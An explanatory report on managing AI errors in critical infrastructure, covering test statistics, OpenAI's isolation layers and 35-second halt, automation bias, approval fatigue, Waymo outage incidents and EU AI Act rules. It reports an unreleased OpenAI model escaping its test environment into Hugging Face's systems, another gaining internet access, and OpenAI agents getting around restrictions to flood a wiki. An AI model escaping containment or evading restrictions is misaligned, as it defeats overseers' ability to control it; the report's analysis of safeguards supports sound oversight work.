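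One technical reason for the slow progress is that a neural network's failure rate is hard to calculate. For ordinary equipment, engineers can combine the known failure rates of a sensor, a logic unit and a valve. A neural network has no comparable parts, so the evidence has to come largely from testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1 time in 100, it must pass about 300 realistic tests in a row. For 1 in 1,000, the number is about 3,000. A new version of the model may need all of the tests again, and their value depends on how well the designers anticipated what could go wrong.

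Using conventional equipment to guard against an AI system's failures avoids most of this difficulty, because the only thing anyone has to prove about the AI is how often it might trigger the safety system. This is the best-supported choice for dangerous processes today. Using AI in the safety function itself makes more sense where no simple sensor can detect the danger, such as a person stepping into a robot's path in poor light.

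### OpenAI's 35-second halt

AI companies face a similar problem with models they are still developing. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety.

OpenAI set out its revised safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to a detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and has its strongest models test those layers for weaknesses. At this stage, it does not yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm.

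OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models stop too, like a valve that closes when it loses power.

In an earlier failure, on 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access through a fault in its isolation. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job did not stop until two and a half hours later, according to 日本時事新聞. A 35-second halt shortens the time it takes to stop a job, but not the time people spend deciding whether to stop it, which may have been most of the delay in this case. OpenAI has also made the halt automatic when monitoring detects that a model has reached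 the internet, which removes the decision time for that kind of error.

How much harm can occur in 35 seconds depends on the system. The level in the factory's tank would rise by about 9 centimetres, while the faulty trading program would lose $175,000. Exchanges have their own halts, but these act on the market rather than the program. Stopping a model does not bring a machine to a safe state. The tank's last target stays in force, as it does when a call to the model times out. A timer in the plant's own controller can solve this by restoring the normal set point of 2 metres whenever no valid instruction has arrived for, say, five minutes.

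Control Room covers OpenAI's research but not its customers' plants. If a supplier had to halt a model that many plants used, they would all lose it at once, which would itself be a common-cause failure. Each plant would need to be able to keep running or shut down safely without the model.

OpenAI wants to support such measures with formal safety cases. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called these cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

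### The cost of isolation and the pressure to connect

Monitoring and isolation cost money, and isolation also reduces performance. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Vyas and colleagues point out that the strongest language models run in the cloud. A plant that uses them exposes information about its process and depends on an outside service to recover from faults. A model on the plant's own computers avoids both problems but is less capable for the same cost. An isolated plant also waits longer for software fixes and help from suppliers.

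As an AI system becomes more useful, the pressure to connect it to other systems grows. OpenAI's models leave isolation when its staff start using them for real work, which gives the models access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk. A factory faces a similar choice when a model has given good advice for a year and could save more money by acting on that advice itself.

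The layer calculation can help with that choice. If an accident would cost $50 million, the plant with an independent alarm and shutdown system has an expected loss of $5,000 a year. If connecting an AI controller means that the alarm no longer counts, the expected loss rises to $50,000 a year. A connection that saves $200,000 a year would then look worthwhile in purely financial terms. But if the connection also lets the AI's error disable the shutdown system, the expected loss rises to $5 million a year.

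On these figures, the owner can reasonably connect the controller but should keep the shutdown system separate, with its own sensor and limits that the AI cannot change. Part of the savings could pay for a new alarm that does not depend on the AI. The calculation leaves out deaths and injuries, and people outside the plant may bear much of the harm without sharing the savings, so an owner who relies on these figures will tend to connect too much.

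## Human supervision

When no equipment can recognise an error, the last safeguard is usually a person. That person may be "in the loop", approving each action, or "on the loop", watching a system that acts by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. Because this review takes place after the system has acted, it may improve later performance but cannot stop the original error.

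| What the person needs | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to check each action while the process waits | Enough to notice, decide and act before the harm occurs |
| Independent information | Evidence that did not come from the AI system | An alarm that still works when the AI system is wrong |
| Skill | The ability to judge a proposal | The ability to take over a process already in trouble |
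| Power to refuse | No penalty for saying no or for the delay | A stop control that leads to a safe state |

A supervisor who lacks time, accurate information or the authority to intervene may be unable to help. The water tank's operator has 200 seconds to stop the pump, but has no reason to stop it if the only display shows the AI model's stuck estimate. The commanders who approved the Minab strike had the power to refuse it but relied on an outdated record.

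### Watching for rare faults

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate. Operators have to monitor the automation, which people do badly, and take over when it fails, although they no longer practise running the process by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

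Bainbridge drew on research that began with wartime radar operators. In a study published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did.

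If the same holds for people who check AI, they will become less reliable as the AI improves. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the checker's miss rate rises from 16% to 30% as a result. The share of outputs with an uncaught error then falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. The better system is still safer, but a tenfold drop in the AI's errors reduces uncaught errors only about fivefold.

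Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) had 24 people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. People noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 82% when its reliability kept changing. People with no other tasks caught most of the failures in either case. Supervisors in many control rooms also have several tasks and a dependable machine, so they are poorly placed to notice a fault.

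*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI that looks for hazards. A model given a narrow task may not report a hazard that nobody asked about, and a person who trusts the model is then unlikely to look for it.

### Loss of skill

In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot, which did not use AI, disconnected. The pilots put a flyable aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

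People who supervise automated systems may need more than practice at the controls. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or working out which instrument had failed.

The most direct evidence about AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The fall is worrying because it appeared within months, but the study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload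 could explain part of it.

### Automation bias in experiments

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. A person makes a commission error by following a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an omission error by failing to act because the machine gave no prompt.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested how 80 students in a simple flight simulation responded when an automated aid made mistakes. Some students had an aid that was usually right, as well as gauges that were always right. They responded to only 59% of the events the aid failed to report, while students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time.

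Professionals make the same mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct in order to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
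|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group did much worse after wrong advice. The suggestions in the second set were right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers would get about 62% of that set right, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. However, an error rate of 30% is much higher than a clinic should tolerate, and readers might respond differently to a tool they had used for years.

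*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four that found no bias, experts did work that resembled their real jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This result does not show whether the doctors would have caught a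 serious mistake.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification alone before they saw the AI's suggestion. They then switched to a wrong answer at a rate of 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other. These rates are much lower than the mammogram results would suggest, perhaps because the participants had already committed to an answer.

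Giving people more time does not reliably reduce automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier studies reached conflicting results on whether time pressure increases this bias, and that the effect may depend on the task.

### When a person and an AI do worse together

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. Many of the doctors with access must have ignored the model when it was right or asked it the wrong questions.

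Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both. A supervisor is therefore most useful in situations the AI handles badly, provided the supervisor can recognise them.

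### Approval fatigue

An AI agent that asks permission for every step can ask hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result of such frequent requests approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

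Anthropic then had an outside firm test 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. It also gave the same commands to an automatic AI check. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | AI check blocked it | AI check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
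| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the AI check caught 89%. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' low rate, because they blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. That fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Together, the human and AI checks would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the AI check alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, people should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the AI allowed, not six, so the commands that the AI missed were evidently hard for people to catch too.

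These are a company's figures in support of its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have read less carefully than people whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI check. Users chose the method themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The evidence against routine approvals is still strong, because the experiment, the approval rates and users' own settings all support the same conclusion.

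### When too many machines ask for help

Even careful supervisors can have too much to do. If 1,000 vehicles each ask a remote assistant for help every ten minutes, staff receive 100 requests a minute. Fifty staff who each handle one request a minute can clear only 50 of them, so the backlog at first grows by 50 requests a minute.

A vehicle waiting for an answer does not send new requests, so the growth slows. It stops when 500 vehicles are stuck, because the other 500 send only 50 requests a minute. By then a vehicle waits about ten minutes for each answer.

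| A moving vehicle asks for help every | Requests a minute at first | Vehicles stuck in the end | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | About 8 | 1 minute |
| 20 minutes | 50 | About 50 | Slightly over 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 500 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 750 | 15 minutes |

If each vehicle normally requests human help every two hours, the company has six times the staff it needs and its records show no problem. But a storm or power cut can make every vehicle request help at once, which is a common-cause failure of the supervision. Halving the number of requests helps as much as doubling the staff, and a company can do the former much faster during an emergency.

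### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, then blocked intersections. AI contributed because the cars' driving software determines when to request help, but the software seems to have worked as its designers intended.

Waymo (2026) told California's regulator in a filing that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go and wait for the reply. The first signals failed at about noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At around 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number, and some cars waited at dark intersections for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

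The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the 829 cars that entered the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops.

People had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Stopping in a traffic lane is not a safe state for a car. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also became overloaded. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold (The Voice of San Francisco, covering the later hearing).

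Two months after the power cut, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants answer requests from the cars but do not watch them. Waymo wrote in a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that answering normally takes seconds and that a car usually resolves its question before anyone replies. Outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge in requests the staff could handle, because Waymo and six other companies refused to tell the senator how often their assistants step in.

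Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so the order in which assistants answered requests may have mattered.

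Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager telling city supervisors in March 2026 that cars in a marked area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This deals with the queue by letting the cars cross without human review. It seems reasonable for dark signals, given how many the cars crossed without help, but it means nobody checks a crossing the car is unsure about.

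That fix also handles only one kind of surge. On 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm and paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Having fewer cars on the road limits the harm from any surge, including one nobody planned for.

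### Whether supervision mainly shifts blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the human supervisor of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" because the supervisor takes the blame when the system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car's AI software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, faulted the company for poor supervision of its drivers.

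On this view, a company gives someone a task that decades of research show people do badly, and blames that person when something goes wrong. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, adds that the promise of human oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable. Routine approvals make this worse because each click creates a record that a person agreed.

A supervisor can also introduce an error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children, then asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This account, from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary, and the agency has not determined the cause. *Remote Back Seat Operators*,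 from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that every company had claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice.

The design was partly to blame because it let one wrong answer from the assistant override a correct stop. Waymo told the senator that it immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. May Mobility, a smaller company, turns such mistakes into training simulations and counsels the assistant, but dismisses assistants for repeated or severe errors. May Mobility's approach seems more likely to reveal a badly worded question or a poor camera view.

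The best reply to Elish's argument is that people have caught errors that no programmed rule covered, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. In October 2018, a faulty sensor led conventional software, which did not use AI, to keep pushing down the nose of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX. The pilots switched off the motor the software was using and landed safely. The next day, a different crew flying the same aircraft did not find that solution, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing had not told pilots about the software.

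The Lion Air flights are evidence for both sides. A person saved the first aircraft when the automation could not, but an airline cannot count on every crew to work out a fault that the manufacturer never explained. If a company does not give supervisors the time, information, skill or authority to intervene, supervision mainly shifts blame to them. A company that relies on supervisors should therefore be able to show that they sometimes reject what the system proposes and are often right when they do.

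### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Requiring fewer, more important approvals gives people more time for each.** Someone with an hour a day for approvals has 18 seconds for each of 200 requests but six minutes for each of ten. Claude Code's users rejected plans 13 times as often as single commands, which suggests that they think harder about larger decisions, though plans also contain more to disagree with. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who relies on the AI check for all his own coding but switches back to manual review when the work affects other teams. A plant could likewise let small changes through automatically and require approval for anything irreversible.

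A system can force a delay or require people to decide before they see its advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide first. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, so staff may look for ways around them. A delay also doesn't help against an error that does its damage in seconds, unless the action itself is delayed, as deletions at Railway now are.

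The evidence for **independent displays** comes more from real cases than from experiments. In 1979, NORAD's false alarm ended because officers could see that the satellites and radars had detected no missiles. Experiments support such displays indirectly, by showing that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to check. An explanation written by the AI is a poor substitute and can increase trust in a wrong answer. An operator monitoring the liquid level in a tank would learn more from a second sensor's reading beside the AI's estimate than from the AI's explanation.

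**Manual practice and planted faults.** In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who did an automated task by hand for ten minutes were much better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals must maintain pathologists' own expertise as AI takes on more of their work. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans so that screeners see threats more often. A control room could do the same with simulated faults, if it kept them off the live warning display. Both measures take staff time every week, and managers may cut them because they show no immediate benefit.

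Using a second AI as a checker is the remedy with the best measured result, 89% against 13.6%, and the AI check did not get worse during long sessions. But Anthropic tested it on written commands that were clearly dangerous. A command to open a drain looks normal unless the checker has been told that a crew is working in the channel. *Trusting the Tool* also examines whether language models, much like people, rely too heavily on assurances from their own tools.

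An AI that checks another AI's actions also needs a person to refer cases to when it is unsure. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the AI check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. That limit is sensible for one programmer, but a company with 1,000 agents has to plan for a single outage that causes hundreds of them to request human approval at the same time.

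## Which sectors are most exposed, and what the law requires

The same AI error can do very different amounts of harm in different sectors because their safeguards differ. A power grid has relays that disconnect a faulty line automatically, while a military targeting team relies mainly on the people who review its list of targets. The table compares eight sectors. A dagger (†) marks an entry that rests mainly on judgement because no survey, official assessment or incident record settles it.

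| Sector | Authority AI holds today | Time to harm | Coupling to other sectors | Reversibility | Independent protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Mostly advice† | Seconds to an hour | High | Supply returns within hours or days | Strong against single faults, weaker in a cascade |
| Water | Mostly advice† | Minutes to hours† | Medium† | None once people drink contaminated water | Varies by utility† |
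| Aviation | Mostly advice† | Seconds to minutes | Medium | Delays clear, crashes are final | Strong |
| Road transport | Direct control in robotaxis | Seconds | Low to medium | Traffic jams clear, injuries may not | Partial† |
| Health care | Mostly advice, direct control in a few devices | Minutes to months† | Low† | Often low† | Uneven† |
| Finance | From advice to direct control | Milliseconds to minutes | High | Exchanges can cancel some trades | Strong on exchanges |
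| Armed forces | Mostly advice | A minute to days | High in a crisis† | None after a strike | Weak† |
| Laboratories | Direct control of recipes, within approved operations | Minutes† | Low† | Spoiled samples are cheap, injuries are not | Good where volumes are small† |

The evidence on how far AI systems can act without human approval is best for finance, where the Bank of England's survey found few fully autonomous uses, and for roads, where robotaxis drive without a person approving each turn. Pentagon officials describe Maven as advisory. Nobody appears to have published a survey like the Bank's for power or water companies. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists mostly forecasts, warnings and monitoring for electricity, but it is meant to explain a law rather than measure what companies use.

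Most of the times in the table come from past failures. For electricity, these include the 22 seconds in Spain in 2025 and the hour in Ohio in 2003. Electricity rates high on coupling because other services fail with it, as they did in the Iberian blackout. The protection column is the least certain because it depends on what each site has installed. Robotaxis, for instance, have backup systems, but one that stops in a lane still blocks traffic.

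Road transport seems the most exposed to AI mistakes today, because software already controls the vehicles and a crash takes seconds. A mistake usually affects one street, unless the whole fleet shares the fault. The armed forces are the most exposed to errors that nobody can undo. Electricity is fairly safe from AI errors for now, largely because AI is allowed to control little of it. If that changes, errors there could do the most damage, because every other sector in the table needs power.

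### Health care and aviation

Doctors use AI mostly for advice and paperwork. In an American Medical Association survey, 66% said they had used it in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, about three quarters of them for radiology. A few medical devices act directly, such as insulin pumps that adjust the dose every few minutes, though many of these use conventional rules rather than AI. Too much insulin can cause harm within hours, but a missed tumour may not do so for months, which makes the mistake hard to notice. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Doctors' own observation was the independent safeguard,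 and it weakens if they start to rely on the alerts.

Aviation gives AI little authority in the air. Regulators expect the probability of a catastrophic failure to be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone cannot show this for a neural network, because it would take roughly three billion flight hours without a failure. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency proposed guidance for AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not for AI that flies without human involvement. Airliners also have collision-avoidance equipment that relies on radio replies from nearby aircraft rather than the controller's radar. It typically issues an instruction to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. It helps only if crews know which instruction to follow when it conflicts with the controller's. In 2002, in an accident that did not involve AI,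 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their equipment's instruction to climb.

### What incident databases show about physical harm

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Neither count measures how many AI failures there are, and the OECD's is about 14 times the database's 2025 average of about 30 a month, even though *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that both draw on news articles.

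Many of the recorded incidents involve no machinery. In MIT's tracker, which is based on the AI Incident Database, systems that generate video, voice or images account for around half of incidents. The share involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Similarly, no major accident in a grid or laboratory is known to have begun with an AI malfunction. Vehicles are an exception, as several of the 148 incidents the database added between May and July 2026 involved autonomous vehicles (Atherton, 2026).

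MIT also finds that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has been falling, but the number of these incidents may still be rising because the total grew so much. For example, if the share had dropped from 40% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, the number would have risen from about 93 to 109. Some incidents may also be miscategorized, since language models assign the categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that it uses them because there are too many incidents for people to classify.

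A more serious problem is what never reaches a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four stages. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The losses at each stage multiply, as in this example with invented probabilities:

| Event | Detected | Recognised as AI | Recorded | Reported | Chance of inclusion |
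|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crash on a city street | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 73% |
| Bad AI forecast that helps cause a pump failure | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0.8% |

If crashes and pump failures were equally common, the database would list about 90 crashes for every pump failure. It is most likely to include sudden, dramatic and clearly AI-related harm to English-speaking consumers, and least likely to include slow or diffuse harm in places without good records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, also warns that the databases over-represent large English-speaking companies.

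Trends over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. It suggests that under-reporting probably far outweighs the increase from public interest. Editors' choices also affect the counts. Atherton explains that some of the new entries came from working through older reports, and that one cluster was a concentrated collection from Kosovo. The databases can therefore show that a kind of failure has happened, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens or which sector is safest.

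### Gartner's forecast and the sceptics

In February 2026 the consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It gave the hypothetical example of a model that misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts power to whole regions. It also argued that developers cannot always predict how a small change in settings will affect a complex model. But the announcement cites no past incident, survey or probability, and Gartner sells research on the subject.

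The mechanism is plausible, because a badly installed router set off the nationwide ground stop of November 2026. But an AI system could cut off a region only if operators gave it that authority or followed its advice without checking. The G20 has 19 member countries, besides two regional unions, so the forecast would have an even chance of coming true over two years if each country's risk were about 1.8% a year. No such shutdown appears to have occurred in any of them from 2023 to 2025, but at that rate there would still be a 35% chance of three years without one. The record therefore counts only slightly against Gartner's forecast.

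Much also depends on what "shut down" means. A regional outage to which AI contributed seems quite possible by 2028, but a nationwide collapse caused by AI alone seems unlikely. Gartner's advice is sensible in either case. Gartner recommends an override for authorised operators, tests on a digital twin before any change, and a way to reverse changes that go wrong.

Sceptics can point to much stronger evidence for older dangers. Around the start of September 2026, attackers in Brandenburg, Germany, fired projectiles containing conductive material at high-voltage lines, causing two short circuits and temporarily shutting down a generating unit. Hours later, an attack on a substation near Cologne disconnected five units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) contrasts these attacks with a story from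 the same week, in which OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and left thousands of messages on an obscure wiki, alarming many people but not disconnecting any power stations.

The research group Climate Central attributed about 80% of major US power outages between 2000 and 2023 to weather. Old equipment and ordinary software faults caused most of the other large failures in the record, including the Microsoft and CrowdStrike outages.

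The sceptics are right about the present, and a utility with a limited budget should probably secure its substations before it worries about rogue agents. The sceptics' evidence is less useful for predicting what will happen when AI has more authority. Some protections also guard against both sabotage and AI errors. The German grid stayed stable after losing the units near Cologne, and a grid that can survive sabotage on that scale should also survive an AI error that disconnects as much generation in the same way.

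### General legal duties

Most of the law that applies to an AI accident does not mention AI. Employers must protect workers from known hazards, manufacturers may have to compensate people injured by a defective product, and airlines, hospitals and power stations must meet the conditions of their licences. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person then must prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Financial markets and weapons also have their own rules.

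General duties like these do not go out of date when the technology changes. But many of them matter only after someone is hurt, and courts have little experience judging what a careful operator of an AI system would have done.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems that apply before an accident happens, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or part of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment, or because it has one of the uses the Act lists.

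Critical infrastructure is on the list, but McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, identifies three conditions for a system to count as high-risk. The supplier must intend the system to be a "safety component". The system must help to run a utility (electricity, heating, gas or water), a road network or critical digital infrastructure. The government must also have designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same program could be high-risk at a designated water company and unregulated at a smaller one without the designation. An operator does not have to tell its AI supplier that it has been designated, but it can demand compliance in the contract.

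*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

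The Commission's examples show where it would draw the line:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that adjusts traffic lights | AI that only analyses traffic flow |
| Water and gas | An AI pressure sensor for drinking water | Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline with separate safety systems |
| Electricity | AI that spots anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts, outage warnings and forecasts of grid imbalances |

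Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. The Commission argues that a false outage warning does not itself create an outage, but this does not address missed warnings, which are more dangerous, as in Ohio in 2003. Its better argument is that a warning program is one precaution among several, though this holds only while operators keep using the others. The Commission also accepts that an error in an imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, yet it excludes these forecasts because the link to harm is indirect.

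A narrow class has advantages. If every forecast counted as safety equipment, utilities would spend money documenting harmless tools and might give up useful ones. But AI in control rooms mostly gives advice, so the rules miss much of its current influence there.

It is also uncertain whether AI that runs a plant counts as a safety component. The Act's introduction, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, describes safety components as not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI controller on which the pumps depended would be necessary, so it might seem to be excluded. The amended definition suggests that it is included, because its failure could endanger people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) cannot settle the matter, since they describe themselves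 as non-binding.

### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027, and delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date.

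The Omnibus leaves most requirements for aviation and machinery to those sectors' own safety laws. The Commission must write equivalent rules for AI in machinery that apply by August 2028.

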